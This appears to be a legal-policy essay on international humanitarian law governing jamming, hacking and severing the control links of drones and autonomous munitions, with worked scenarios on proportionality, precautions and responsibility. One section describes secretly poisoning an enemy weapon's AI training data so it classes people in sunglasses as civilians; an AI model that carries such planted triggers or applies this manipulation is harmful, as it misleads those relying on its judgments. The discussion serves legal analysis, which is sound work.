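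Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues, by contrast, that the preference for a human on the loop is not only normative. A tether certainly has practical benefits, since it lets an army use information that arrives after launch and, as with the Patriot batteries in Iraq, halt a weapon that has started to hit the wrong targets.

The main objection to a tether is that it limits range, numbers and speed. CSIS calls dependence on a continuous link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Distance and hills can weaken the link, which limits range. Each operator can supervise only a few weapons, and a Carnegie Mellon University researcher said in 2026 that drones still generally need one pilot each. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that a decision cycle with a human at the "decide"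 step can only run at human speed. But that article is mainly about cyber defence, and it accepts that autonomous lethal decisions raise questions "we are not ready to answer".

In the earlier time budget, a drone's final run lasts 12 seconds, the link uses 1.5 of them and each decision takes 5, so one operator can properly check two drones that dive at the same moment. Two hundred simultaneous dives would need 100 operators. Looser supervision needs far fewer people. One person could follow a whole group on its way to the target area and send a single stop order if refugees appeared on the road, though this would not help the children who run up to one of the trucks in the last ten seconds. The stop order would need only a few hundred bits, so it could reach much farther through jamming than video could.

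## Is it lawful to attack an enemy's control over its weapons?

The law of war usually permits an army to jam an enemy drone, hack its control software or bomb its relay. The equipment belongs to the enemy's forces, and breaking the control link may save the people the weapon would have struck. But if the weapon then flies into a block of flats, the side that broke the link helped cause the crash, and lawyers disagree about whether that side had to weigh the danger first.

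The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and forms part of international humanitarian law (IHL). *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a UNIDIR report by Biggio and Kastelic (2026), describes the treaty's rules on the conduct of hostilities as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty. A lawyer advising the side that wants to interfere would ask whether the act is an "attack" in the legal sense, whether its target is a military objective, how much civilian harm it may cause, and what the side must do to reduce that harm. The weapon's owner also has duties, but these do not release the other side from its own.

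### When interference counts as an attack

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A defensive act can therefore be an attack. Attacks can be lawful, but stricter rules apply to them.

| Rule in Additional Protocol I | If the act is an attack | If it is another kind of military operation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim only at military objectives (Article 48) | Applies | Applies, though lawyers dispute this for jamming |
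| Hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive (Articles 51 and 57) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Verify the target, choose the means that do least harm, and cancel if the facts change (Article 57(2)) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Take constant care to spare civilians (Article 57(1)) | Applies | Applies |
| Protect civilians under one's own control (Article 58) | Applies | Applies |

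In the dispute in the first row, Biggio and Kastelic apply Article 48 to every military operation, whereas Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, write in *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024) that the law sometimes allows armies to jam civilian equipment.

Bombing a relay is an attack under any definition. So is a cyber operation that starts a fire in a control station, because lawyers consider the violence of the effects as well as the means. They disagree about operations that cause no physical damage. Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 states had mentioned the notion of attack in their published positions on cyber operations. Six require physical harm or something close to it, twelve take a broader view that can include stopping a system from working, and six leave the matter open. At least one of the twelve counts even a temporary,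 reversible loss of service. If that state applied the same reasoning to radio, most jamming would count as an attack.

The count depends on how one reads rather vague sentences. Biggio and Kastelic put New Zealand in the narrow group, but the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical case with legal analysis on the website of NATO's cyber defence centre, lists it in the broad one.

Jamming has traditionally not met the legal definition of an attack. Lawless and Nasu give the usual reason, that its effects are temporary and destroy nothing. They accept that jamming becomes an attack when the side doing it intends death or destruction, for instance by trying to make aircraft collide. They consider it debatable whether jamming is an attack when that side merely foresees the harm.

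Maxime Nijs of Ghent University takes a firmer position in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). Nijs imagines that State Beta sends GPS-guided attack drones at State Alpha's military headquarters. Alpha jams GPS over a wide area, and one of the drones hits an apartment building. Nijs considers the jamming an attack because Alpha could foresee that some drones would crash. Destroying the drones is itself physical harm, so by this reasoning the jamming might be an attack even if they all fell on empty fields.

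Graff and Yde reach nearly the opposite conclusion about control links in *Elektronisk krigsførelse i folkeretligt perspektiv*, a 2023 background paper for Denmark's defence ministry. They write that jamming a drone's control signal will not normally cause foreseeable destruction, because the great majority of drones have backups and safety functions that stop them from crashing. Nijs writes about navigation signals instead, but also asks whether physical harm will follow, so the main disagreement is about how drones behave.

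Graff and Yde's assumption holds for a surveillance drone that flies home when it loses contact. It holds less well for loitering munitions, since some can only destroy themselves when fuel runs low, and it fails for a weapon whose crew has set it to finish the attack if it loses contact. Whether jamming is an attack may therefore depend on the enemy's lost-link settings, which armies seldom publish.

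Even the narrow definition may cover some jamming. Israel requires physical damage, but it also says that shutting down the electricity at a military airfield would be an attack if it was expected to make an aircraft crash. The same reasoning seems to apply to jamming a drone's link to make it crash.

### Shared satellites, cables and power supplies

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A relay that carries orders to armed drones easily meets both conditions, but a mast that the enemy has stopped using for military traffic probably does not.

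Many links also serve civilians. A satellite may carry drone video and telephone calls, and one power line may feed a command post and a clinic. Military use can turn such an object into a military objective if it meets both parts of the test, and the civilian harm then belongs in the assessment of proportionality. (Systems that also carry nuclear orders bring a separate danger of escalation.)

Biggio and Kastelic give the example of a power grid that feeds two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. Malware in the grid's control system will probably cause fires in both. The fires make this an attack under either definition, but states disagree about which losses in the civilian centre the attacker must count. Of the 11 states that have taken a position on digital data, seven treat it as an object in the legal sense, two do not, and two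 want further study. A planner from one of the seven would have to count the lost records as civilian damage, while a planner from one of the two that do not would count the building, the servers, and any harm to people that losing the records would foreseeably cause.

The disagreement widens when an attack causes no physical destruction. On the narrow reading, a system that stops working has suffered damage only if someone has to replace its parts. The 2022 operation against the KA-SAT satellite network cut remote access to thousands of German wind turbines. Planners who took the narrow view would count any modems that needed new components but could ignore the lost connections. They would still have to count some of the consequences of losing those connections. Denmark, which takes the narrow view, is one of several states that count foreseeable indirect harm. The Cyber Law Toolkit illustrates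 such harm with intensive-care patients who die because a cyber operation has cut off their hospital's electricity.

Interfering with satellites may do much of its harm outside the war. Simonen (2026), in *Targeting a Satellite*, stresses that the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets also protects civilians of states that are not fighting. Russian jamming has disrupted aviation and navigation in northern Norway and around the Baltic, and Simonen discusses the view that this is largely a side effect of operations with other aims, such as defending against Ukrainian drones. If jamming does not count as an attack, Russia does not have to consider whether that side effect is excessive.

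Kuplic and Sawmiller, in *Humanity on the final frontier*, describe distinguishing civilian from military space systems as one of the main difficulties of applying IHL in space. An attacker can reduce this problem by its choice of interference method. A jammer aimed at a satellite's receiver may disrupt everyone who uses that channel, while one aimed at terminals near the front affects only the users within its range.

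Hospitals have additional protection under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which requires armies to respect and protect medical units. The ICRC reads this as forbidding intentional disruption of a hospital's medical communications. Lawless and Nasu object that a hospital's radio signals look like everyone else's, so the operator of a jammer often cannot tell them apart. Their objection is fair when an army jams a whole frequency band, but much weaker when it cuts a cable that its own maps show running to a hospital.

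### Who counts the harm from a weapon cut loose?

Suppose an attack drone is flying towards an ammunition store. The defenders jam it, and it drifts off course and falls on a school. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It is disputed whether the defenders must include the danger to the school in that calculation when the explosive was the enemy's.

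The legal scholar William Boothby argues that a defender who only deflects a weapon need not count the harm it then causes to civilians. Boothby calls this a "parry", as Kwik (2024) explains in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* The defender does not take over the munition in order to use it, so the owner remains the attacker. The owner also launched the weapon, chose its route and decided what it would do if it lost contact. If defenders had to count the harm, an unscrupulous army could program its drones to strike at random when they lose contact, then rely on the danger to nearby civilians to deter jamming.

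Nijs replies that Article 49 does not require control over where the weapon lands. An act can be an attack if harm is reasonably foreseeable, even if the harm falls on someone other than the target. The defender in Nijs's example has still not directed an attack at the apartment building, because the drones were the target and the residents were incidental victims, but the defender must weigh the residents' lives against the advantage of stopping the drones. Nijs adds that this advantage is less concrete if the drones may have backup navigation that defeats the jamming, and the law then tolerates less civilian harm.

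Comparing jamming with bombing makes Nijs's position more persuasive. Bombing a relay is certainly an attack, so its planners must weigh the incidental harm they can foresee. That should include harm from munitions that fall on a town because the relay has been destroyed. Jamming the relay could cause the same harm, so it would be strange if planners had to weigh that harm only when they used a bomb.

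There is also a risk that neither side accounts for the harm jamming causes. Nijs argues that if jamming is an attack in its own right, the weapon's owner need not include that harm in its proportionality assessment. The jamming side might leave it out too. Kwik fears that legal uncertainty could lead to much the same result, with each side calling the other the attacker and neither taking the precautions required of attackers.

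Boothby's strongest point is that the enemy chose what its weapon does when the link is lost. Under the law on human shields, an army may not go ahead with a disproportionate strike just because the enemy put the civilians in danger. The same logic suggests that a commander who jams the link must still weigh the harm to civilians, even if a reckless setting in the enemy's software contributes to it. The setting does affect what the commander could foresee. A commander whose engineers have read the code of a captured munition knows roughly what it will do when the link fails, but one who meets a new model may have no reason to expect it to start searching for targets.

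Counting foreseeable harm is therefore the better view, although no court has settled the point and experienced lawyers reject it. Its drawback is that an enemy who uses dangerous settings makes jamming over a town harder to justify. But the jamming can still be lawful, because stopping a strike on a headquarters is a considerable advantage that can outweigh a considerable risk.

### Four missiles in Scenario 27

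In *Scenario 27* of the Cyber Law Toolkit, State A has advanced networked missiles, while State B has few modern weapons but a capable team of hackers in its defence ministry. In the first of four incidents, State A redirects its own missile. In the other three, State B hacks into the missile's systems. None of the incidents involves jamming. The Toolkit starts from the view that an act is an attack if someone deliberately launches it knowing that its effects will be violent, even if they don't wish to cause harm.

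In Incident 1, State A fires at a building it believes to be a military objective, learns mid-flight that civilians live there, and steers the missile into an empty car park. Pilots call this a "shift cold". Some lawyers treat the diversion as part of the original attack because the weapon and crew are the same. Others treat it as cancelling the attack if its only purpose is to spare civilians. The toolkit concludes that it can be both a cancellation and a new attack, because State A has chosen a new place for the explosion.

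IHL treats anything that is not a military objective as civilian, including an empty car park. State A was obliged to call off the first strike, yet it appears to have broken the ban on attacking civilian objects by doing so. The American officer who steered a missile away from a church and into a field during the Kosovo war would have the same problem. The toolkit suggests that the answer may be a legal defence for the attacker or a narrower definition of a civilian object, but does not choose between them.

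**Incident 2.** State A fires a missile at a military objective in State B. State B expects the strike to kill civilians, so it takes control of the missile and sends it back into a civilian neighbourhood in State A. This is a new, unlawful attack by State B. Its duty under Article 58 to protect its own people does not justify the attack, because the article requires only "feasible" measures, which under the toolkit's interpretation exclude those that break other rules. Van Benthem had proposed the same way to resolve this conflict between rules in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021).

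**Incident 3.** State B again tries to take over an incoming missile, but State A fights back. While they struggle for control, the missile crashes in a neighbourhood in State B with no sign of a military objective. Investigators cannot tell who was in control at the last moment when someone could have prevented the crash. According to the toolkit, State A's launch was an attack, but State B's hack was not. The missile was heading for State B's own territory, so State B did not direct violence "against the adversary".

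State B may still have failed to take constant care, or to protect its own civilians under Article 58, if it could predict that the struggle would put them at greater risk. The toolkit also finds a breach of the right to life under human rights law if people died in the crash. State B created the danger without any guarantee that it could control the missile, so it cannot argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

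Nijs's reasoning would lead to a different answer on whether the hack was an attack. The toolkit's answer depends on where the missile fell, which was a neighbourhood belonging to State B. Nijsـconsiders who owns the thing the defender interfered with. Because it belongs to the enemy, Nijs treats jamming as an attack even when the victims are the defender's own people. Defenders mostly jam weapons over territory they hold, so the two approaches give different answers in what is probably the most common case. The advantage of Nijs's approach is that civilians keep the protection of the proportionality rule regardless of which army holds their town.

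**Incident 4.** Acting on poor intelligence, State A aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood in State B, believing it to be a military objective. State B does not know about the mistake. Its commander orders the hackers to alter the missile's course slightly, towards the same neighbourhood, so that State B can accuse State A of a war crime. Civilians die, and nobody can establish whether more or fewer would have died without the hack.

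The toolkit again finds that State B's act was not an attack under IHL, since the victims were under State B's own control. The act clearly violated their right to life. It is harder to say whether State A broke its duties, because the hack, not State A's mistake, determined where the missile fell.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 58 requires a state to intercept missiles by hacking, as opposed to building shelters beforehand. It is also unclear how to divide responsibility when control is in dispute. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, says it may be impossible to assign responsibility to either side, whereas the toolkit says the answer is likely to depend on the circumstances. None of the incidents involves a contested missile landing in a third country, so it is also unresolved how the law applies when neither side can say that the victims were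 its own.

Incident 3 is the closest parallel to jamming because State B intervened without knowing where the missile would go, although a jammer doesn't steer a missile or compete for control of it. If State B can be answerable for a danger it created through a failed hack, it should also be possible to hold a state answerable for successfully jamming a missile and leaving no one in control of it.

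### Sunglasses, smoke and poisoned data

Kwik asks the same question about countermeasures that exploit how AI systems learn from data. An army might secretly corrupt an enemy weapon's training data so that the weapon's software classes anyone in sunglasses as a civilian, then issue sunglasses to its own soldiers. The weapon now behaves differently, although nobody has fired anything or taken over the controls. Kwik sorts such measures by what the interfering side wants, knows or suspects will happen.

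| What the interfering side wants | Example | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its owner's forces | Corrupted software labels the owner's tanks as hostile | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | Patterned bags, handed out at a market, make a gun turret fire on villagers | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| The weapon wastes its shots on anything else | A drone swarm sees tanks that are not there | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
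| The weapon overlooks real targets | The sunglasses | Usually not |
| The weapon becomes less accurate in general | Smoke blinds a laser-guided bomb | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |

The sunglasses themselves are therefore probably not an attack, since they make the weapon less violent. They might be perfidy, which means abusing the enemy's respect for protected people. Kwik doubts this when only software is involved, arguing that a machine cannot be deceived in the legal sense. But Kwik thinks the argument for perfidy is stronger if a human operator calls off a strike because of the false label.

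For the third row, Kwik cites false intelligence that Britain sent to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets and did not want homes destroyed. Kwik's test would be whether they could foresee that homes would be hit. Under the Cyber Law Toolkit's approach to incident 3, the deception could not count as a British attack on Britain's own suburbs, whatever Britain foresaw.

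Kwik is stricter than the Oslo Manual about interference with an enemy's weapons. Under the manual, someone who seizes control of a weapon is responsible for its use, to a degree that depends on how much control they have and for how long. Someone who only interferes with the weapon has an attacker's duties if they choose its targets, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will become indiscriminate, the manual suggests that they have the lesser duties of taking constant care and protecting their own civilians. Kwik would impose an attacker's full duties in that case too, because the weapon's owner often can't detect the interference until it takes effect.

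Jamming a command link is most like the smoke in the last row, since the jamming side wants the weapon to fail but has little control over how it fails. Kwik's reason for shifting the duties to that side does not fully apply here, because jamming is usually obvious and the owner could have prepared for it by choosing a safe response to lost contact. The harm from jamming may be easier to foresee, though, since someone who jams a munition knows what is underneath it at that moment. Corrupted training data may take effect months later in a place that nobody can predict, and Kwik accepts that it will often be too remote to count as an attack.

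Even if a countermeasure is not an attack, the basic rule of distinction and the duty of constant care still limit its use. They would forbid, in Kwik's example, a measure that would obviously send an armed machine on a rampage in a crowded street. But the side using a countermeasure that is not an attack does not have to judge whether less obvious harm would be excessive.

### Precautions when technology is "turned off"

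If interference is an attack, Article 57 requires the side carrying it out to take all feasible precautions, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances. Nijs argues that the defenders of a headquarters in a densely populated area must consider shooting the drones down or using directed-energy weapons instead of jamming, where those would do less harm. They might also jam earlier, while the drones are over open country, or use a narrow beam that affects fewer receivers. Beforehand, they can find out what the enemy's weapons do when they lose contact. Wreckage can help with this, as when Ukrainian investigators found readable targeting code in a Russian drone.

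Blank's 2025 essay *The Law of Armed Conflict*, on applying the law "in the dark", considers wars in which one side has jammed, spoofed or destroyed the other's satellites, sensors and communications. Blank mainly argues that an army's duties stay the same while the means of meeting them change. An army without drones must still verify its targets, but it may have to rely on scouts, maps and information gathered before the fighting. IHL does not require any particular technology, and an army that loses its precision weapons may use simpler ones if the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

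Blank writes mainly about the army that has lost its equipment, but the argument also applies to the army that did the damage. That army cannot excuse carelessness by saying that war is confusing, because it chose to create the confusion. It may also have disrupted its own systems, since a powerful jammer affects friendly receivers too. If its own surveillance drones stop working, it must use whatever information is left to judge the danger to civilians.

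Commanders do not have to predict an attack's effects correctly. Blank cites the Galić case, in which the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". This test protects a commander who jams a weapon and is surprised by a secret setting. It gives less protection to a commander who had captured munitions stored in a warehouse and never asked anyone to examine them.

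Blank also shows why a strict rule against jamming could increase the risk to civilians. Electronic and cyber operations can disable air defences with little or no risk to civilians, and an army that cannot use these operations may bomb the defences instead. A duty to choose the least harmful means will therefore often favour jamming, as long as the affected weapons fail safely. Blank raises the case of someone cutting the human connection to an autonomous weapon already in the field, but does not resolve it.

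### A relay above a town

Ten loitering munitions are circling over a town, looking for four artillery guns that its defenders have placed on the outskirts. The operators see and control all ten through one relay aircraft. The defenders can jam the relay. The numbers that follow are invented.

In the first case, the defenders have captured and tested several munitions of this model. When contact fails, they fly to a field outside the town, land and make their warheads safe. Suppose that one in a hundred goes wrong and injures one civilian on average:

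expected civilian casualties = 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1

The relay is plainly a military objective. Graff and Yde would not count jamming it as an attack, because the munitions land safely. States that count a loss of function as an attack might disagree, but the jamming would still be proportionate, since the expected harm is tiny beside the value of four guns and their crews. The defenders should still check whether the town's ambulances use the same frequencies. Shooting the relay down would cut the same link, but the wreck might land on someone.

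In the second case, the munitions are a new model. The defenders' staff think there is a 60 per cent chance that they will land safely, a 30 per cent chance that they will drop where they are, and a 10 per cent chance that they will pick targets for themselves. They expect an average of 0, 0.2 and 1.5 civilian casualties per munition respectively:

expected civilian casualties = 10 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5) = 2.1

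If all ten run the same software with the same settings, they will probably all do the same thing. The average of 2.1 casualties then reflects a good chance of none, a smaller chance of about two and a one-in-ten chance of about fifteen. IHL sets no figure at which harm becomes excessive, and the commander has to consider the worst outcome as well as the average.

Nijs would treat the jamming as an attack and require the commander to weigh these casualties against the guns. Lawless and Nasu would say it is debatable whether the jamming is an attack. On the Cyber Law Toolkit's reasoning, it might not be one, because the town is the defenders' own, but the defenders would still owe its people constant care and respect for their right to life. The staff can see that the munitions are armed and above houses, so not knowing what the munitions will do doesn't justify putting the risk at zero.

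Jamming could well be lawful if the operators are about to strike the guns and the defenders have nothing else that works. It is much harder to justify if the guns can get under cover within five minutes, or if interceptors could bring the munitions down over fields.

If they have a few minutes, the defenders could also leave the relay alone and point a directional jammer at a single munition as it passes over open ground. If the munition lands and shuts down, the other nine will probably do the same if they lose contact, unless their crews have chosen different settings. If it starts searching for targets, the staff will have learned this while only one warhead is out of contact, over a field, and before they risk the same response from all ten over the town.

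## Who is responsible for what a cut-off weapon does?

The crew that sent ten munitions over the town also has legal duties, which continue after the defenders jam the relay. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Complying requires someone to notice the change and stop the weapon, and a commander whose link has failed may be unable to do either.

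The treaty places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its sentence on cancelling an attack does not specify who must act, so it seems to cover anyone who can still stop the weapon. The ICRC describes this duty as doing everything feasible to cancel the attack. When no order can reach the weapon, cancelling by radio is not feasible, so the crew does not break the law by failing to do it. Lawyers then have to look at the crew's earlier choices, such as how long they let the weapon search and what they set it to do if it lost its link.

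### Refugees on a supply road

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at 14:00 to search six kilometres of an enemy supply road for 40 minutes. The munition attacks any armoured vehicle it recognises, while an operator 15 km away watches its video and can veto each strike. Scouts have seen no civilians on the road that morning, so the launch looks lawful. At 14:10 the enemy jams the link between the operator and the munition. At 14:15 families fleeing a nearby village drive onto the road. Five minutes later the munition finds an armoured carrier among their cars and attacks, killing eleven civilians.

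If a scout radios at 14:16 that there are refugees on the road, the commander must do whatever is still feasible, which might mean sending up a relay drone, warning the families or asking nearby air defences to shoot the munition down. A dead link does not excuse a commander who ignores these options. If nobody on the commander's side learns of the refugees, lawyers can judge only what the crew and its superiors did beforehand.

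Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that people can make the legally required judgement before launch. Programmers and commanders turn that judgement into limits, such as a level of expected civilian harm at which the weapon does not fire. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest, for example, that in intense fighting it would generally be reasonable to value an enemy tank at one civilian. The commander then decides whether the limits suit the place and the moment, and the legal test is whether the decision to launch was reasonable. That decision becomes harder to justify as time passes, because the facts behind the limits go out of date.

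Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes further, arguing that Article 57 requires an analysis but not a human to carry it out. Jensen borrows the example of a pilot who bombs through cloud, relying on the aircraft's computer and on superiors who checked the target. In Jensen's view, every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, using either outside information or its own sensors. The munition on the road would meet this requirement only if its software could recognise the families' cars and call off the strike.

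But Jensen also says that the duty to cancel an attack applies only until launch, since nobody can recall a missile or a shell. A munition that searches for 40 minutes may pick its target long after launch, so if it were treated like a shell, the duty would not cover any of the search.

The ICRC draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same article. It argues that because attackers must stay ready to cancel an attack, neither advance instructions nor a self-deactivation feature can be a sufficient precaution on its own. Users must be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, which includes understanding how it reacts to jamming and spoofing. The ICRC calls launching a weapon without that understanding "tantamount to blind firing". If the user cannot monitor the weapon and step in, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or disable itself.

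This last demand has a precedent in a 1907 Hague convention, which banned drifting naval mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them.

These positions differ less in the road case than in general. The ICRC, like Schmitt and Thurnher, would judge the commander by what was foreseeable at 14:00. They also agree that an attacker may have to choose a different weapon if it would spare civilians with no real loss of military advantage. Here that weapon might be a fibre-optic drone, since the operator is only 15 km away.

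The remaining disagreement is about how much risk a commander may accept. The ICRC's standard requires every possible strike to be lawful, so the launch was unlawful unless the crew could keep civilians off the road or keep the weapon away from them. Schmitt and Thurnher do not require perfection, so under their test the launch might be reasonable if the risk was small enough. Their test is workable, provided the commander counts the risk of jamming.

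### Jamming that everyone expects

In a footnote on jamming, Schmitt and Thurnher write that commanders who know it is common where the weapon will operate should recognise that launch is probably their last chance to exercise judgement. Near a front where jammers stop many drones, a commander's staff can expect lost links and estimate the risk beforehand.

Take some invented numbers. Civilians use the road about once every five hours, or 0.2 times an hour, and the staff see a 60 per cent chance that the enemy will jam the link ten minutes into the flight. The munition would then search unsupervised for half an hour. If civilians arrive at random:

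chance of an arrival in that half-hour = 1 − e^(−0.2 × 0.5) = 9.5 per cent

chance of jamming followed by an arrival = 0.6 × 9.5 = about 6 per cent

If the crew sets the munition to leave the road and land after five minutes without contact, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Refugees often move in waves after shelling, so the risk could be much higher on some days. The staff could have calculated this before 14:00. A commander would struggle to defend the launch as reasonable after accepting a 6 per cent chance that a single setting would have cut to 1 per cent.

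*Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by Miller, a US Army lawyer, offers a rule for choosing that setting. The commander may tell the weapon to continue when contact breaks if the mission would be lawful without supervision, but must tell it to stop attacking if the mission would be lawful only with supervision. If the weapon cannot take such an instruction and nobody can protect its link, the commander should plan as though it were fully autonomous from the start. So if the staff accepted a 40-minute search only because an operator would be watching, the crew should have set the munition to stop attacking at 14:10.

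To follow this rule, a commander must know what the weapon actually does when it loses contact, and much of that knowledge should come from the weapon's legal review. Article 36 of the protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, they generally leave out proportionality, which depends on the particular attack, and need not consider every possible misuse.

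However, flying without a link is part of the expected use of a weapon meant for a heavily jammed front. A reviewer should therefore find out what the weapon does when its link or satellite navigation fails, and when its position signals are false. The reviewer could then approve it with conditions, such as requiring crews near villages to set a five-minute limit on flight without contact.

The ICRC says a state must repeat the review if a change alters how the weapon selects or engages targets. A software update clearly does this if it makes a munition that used to land after losing contact keep searching instead. Jensen, who relies heavily on reviews as a safeguard, concedes that states have not always strictly observed the requirement to conduct them. Even a thorough review does little good if its findings stay in the ministry. Miller wants senior commanders to make sure that the people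 who launch the weapon know how it performed in tests, including how often it mistook civilian objects for targets.

### Crime, command and the state

Failing to take precautions breaches the law but is not automatically a crime. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The commander in the example did not know at 14:00 that the families would come, so a prosecution would probably fail. It would have a much better chance if the commander had known that cars already filled the road and that the munition could not detect civilians close to its target. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants where the two are mixed. In their view, its designers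 are liable only if they built it specifically to commit a crime.

Jensen believes that autonomous weapons leave no "accountability gap" because, in Jensen's reading, the duties in Article 57 cover commanders at every level and the people who research, produce, review and approve the weapon, as well as whoever launches it. But all these people can have duties without any of them being guilty of a crime. Suppose the reviewer assumed crews would keep the munition away from villages, the crew assumed the reviewer had tested it under jamming, and eleven people died. Both were careless, but quite possibly nobody committed a war crime. Jensen cites a partial remedy from the legal scholar Laura Dickinson: administrative inquiries, which can punish individuals or reform an organisation without proof of criminal intent.

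Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Miller would apply the same standard to a commander who fails to prevent an autonomous weapon's unlawful use of force. This stretches the doctrine, because the protocol refers to a breach by "a subordinate" and a munition cannot commit a crime. If the crew did nothing criminal, there may be no crime for the superior to answer for. Superiors still have duties of their own, including training their forces and reporting and investigating possible violations.

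Those duties matter most after the first incident. Miller compares an autonomous weapon's error to an unexpected fault in a satellite-guided bomb. The first such error is probably not a violation, but it becomes one if commanders keep using the bombs without investigating. Michael Meier, a senior US Army adviser on the law of war, told Miller, "It all comes down to whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable." After the deaths on the road, a brigade that keeps the same lost-link setting cannot claim that the next such strike was unexpected. A superior who received the report and never passed it on may be more to blame than the next crew. Miller's comparison is too lenient on the first crew, though, if the result was predictable from the munition's settings.

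A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. The careless reviewer and the careless crew both acted for the same state, so a court could consider their failures together even if it could convict neither. Someone must still show that the state broke a rule, since civilian deaths alone do not prove it. Few international courts can hear such a case without the consent of the states involved.

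A state might plead that enemy jamming made it impossible to obey the law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, recognises such an excuse in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The excuse covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control, but not a situation that the state helped to create or a risk that it accepted. If a state programs a munition to keep searching and sends it into an area known to be full of jammers, it has helped to create the situation and accepted the risk.

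The side that jams a weapon may have duties of its own, but its part in causing the deaths does not clear the side that launched the weapon. The launching side's responsibility depends on whether it could reasonably have foreseen the interference and guarded against it.

| What the enemy does | Is the launching commander at fault? | Has the launching state broken the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Jams the link in a familiar way, and the weapon keeps searching as its crew set it to | Yes, if only supervision made the launch acceptable | Probably, for the same reason |
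| Jams the link, and the weapon ignores a stop setting that worked in tests | Probably not, the first time | Only if testing or review was careless |
| Sends false position signals where spoofing is common | Yes, if the weapon's limits relied on satellite position alone | Probably |
| Takes control through an unknown flaw and picks a new target | No | Probably not, unless officials ignored warnings about security |

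If the commander's own side did the jamming, the state cannot blame the enemy at all.

### Records that stop when the link does

To place a real incident in this table, investigators need to know what happened after contact failed, but their records of that period are the least complete. In the road example, the control station's recording ends at 14:10. Anything the munition stored about the next ten minutes was probably destroyed in the explosion, and any surviving pieces are on a road controlled by the enemy, which can examine the wreck and publish whatever suits it.

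Miller argues that investigators must be able to find out why an autonomous weapon did something unexpected. Otherwise commanders will probably have to restrict its use severely or give it up. Miller has in mind software that is too complex to explain, but jamming creates the same problem with simple software, because the evidence is destroyed when the warhead explodes. A criminal court would have to acquit if it could not rule out that the enemy had taken control, which gives a careless army a reason not to want good records.

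The missing data matters less for questions about the launch. The crew's orders, the settings it loaded, the scouts' reports, the test results and the legal review all existed before 14:10, and they show what the commander could have foreseen. The data matters more when investigators have to decide whether the munition malfunctioned or the enemy steered it. If the jamming blocks only orders to the munition and not its video, the control station will still have a full recording of the strike. A weapon could also send a message before each attack giving its position, its mode and the type of target it has recognised. Like a stop order, this message could be short enough to get through heavy jamming.

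### Advance control directives

An army could also write down before launch what a weapon may do without contact, and have a named commander sign it. *Meaningful Human Command* calls such a document an "advance control directive", which governs an autonomous system for a set period when people cannot communicate with it or intervene. These directives are modeled on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

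The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would record the commander's aims and tolerance for risk, and state who is responsible for each of the weapon's functions. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged weapons and the records that the weapon must keep. Commanders would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and other specialists by running simulated missions, slowed down so that they can examine each decision. One war-gaming tool already lets staff delay messages and corrupt sensor data to see how this impairs decisions. The weapon would record its actions while out of contact and transmit the record when communication resumes. This works only if the weapon survives, as a returning drone does, so it would not work for a munition that explodes.

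For the supply road, a directive might require the munition to stop attacking as soon as contact fails, wait over a disused quarry for five minutes, then land there and make its warhead safe. Investigators would know who approved those instructions and what that person knew at the time. If the munition attacked the carrier anyway, they would have good reason to suspect a fault or a takeover. If the directive had required it to keep searching, the signature on it would show that the commander chose that risk.

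*Meaningful Human Command* itself cites a wealth of evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways that nobody planned for. Battles change at least as fast. The paper responds that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people are able to plan for. That is plausible for an order to land in a quarry but much less so for an order to keep attacking unless civilians appear, because the munition would have to recognise civilians by itself. Its software's confidence score of 95 per cent may be unreliable in fog, or when the enemy has put out cardboard trucks as decoys.

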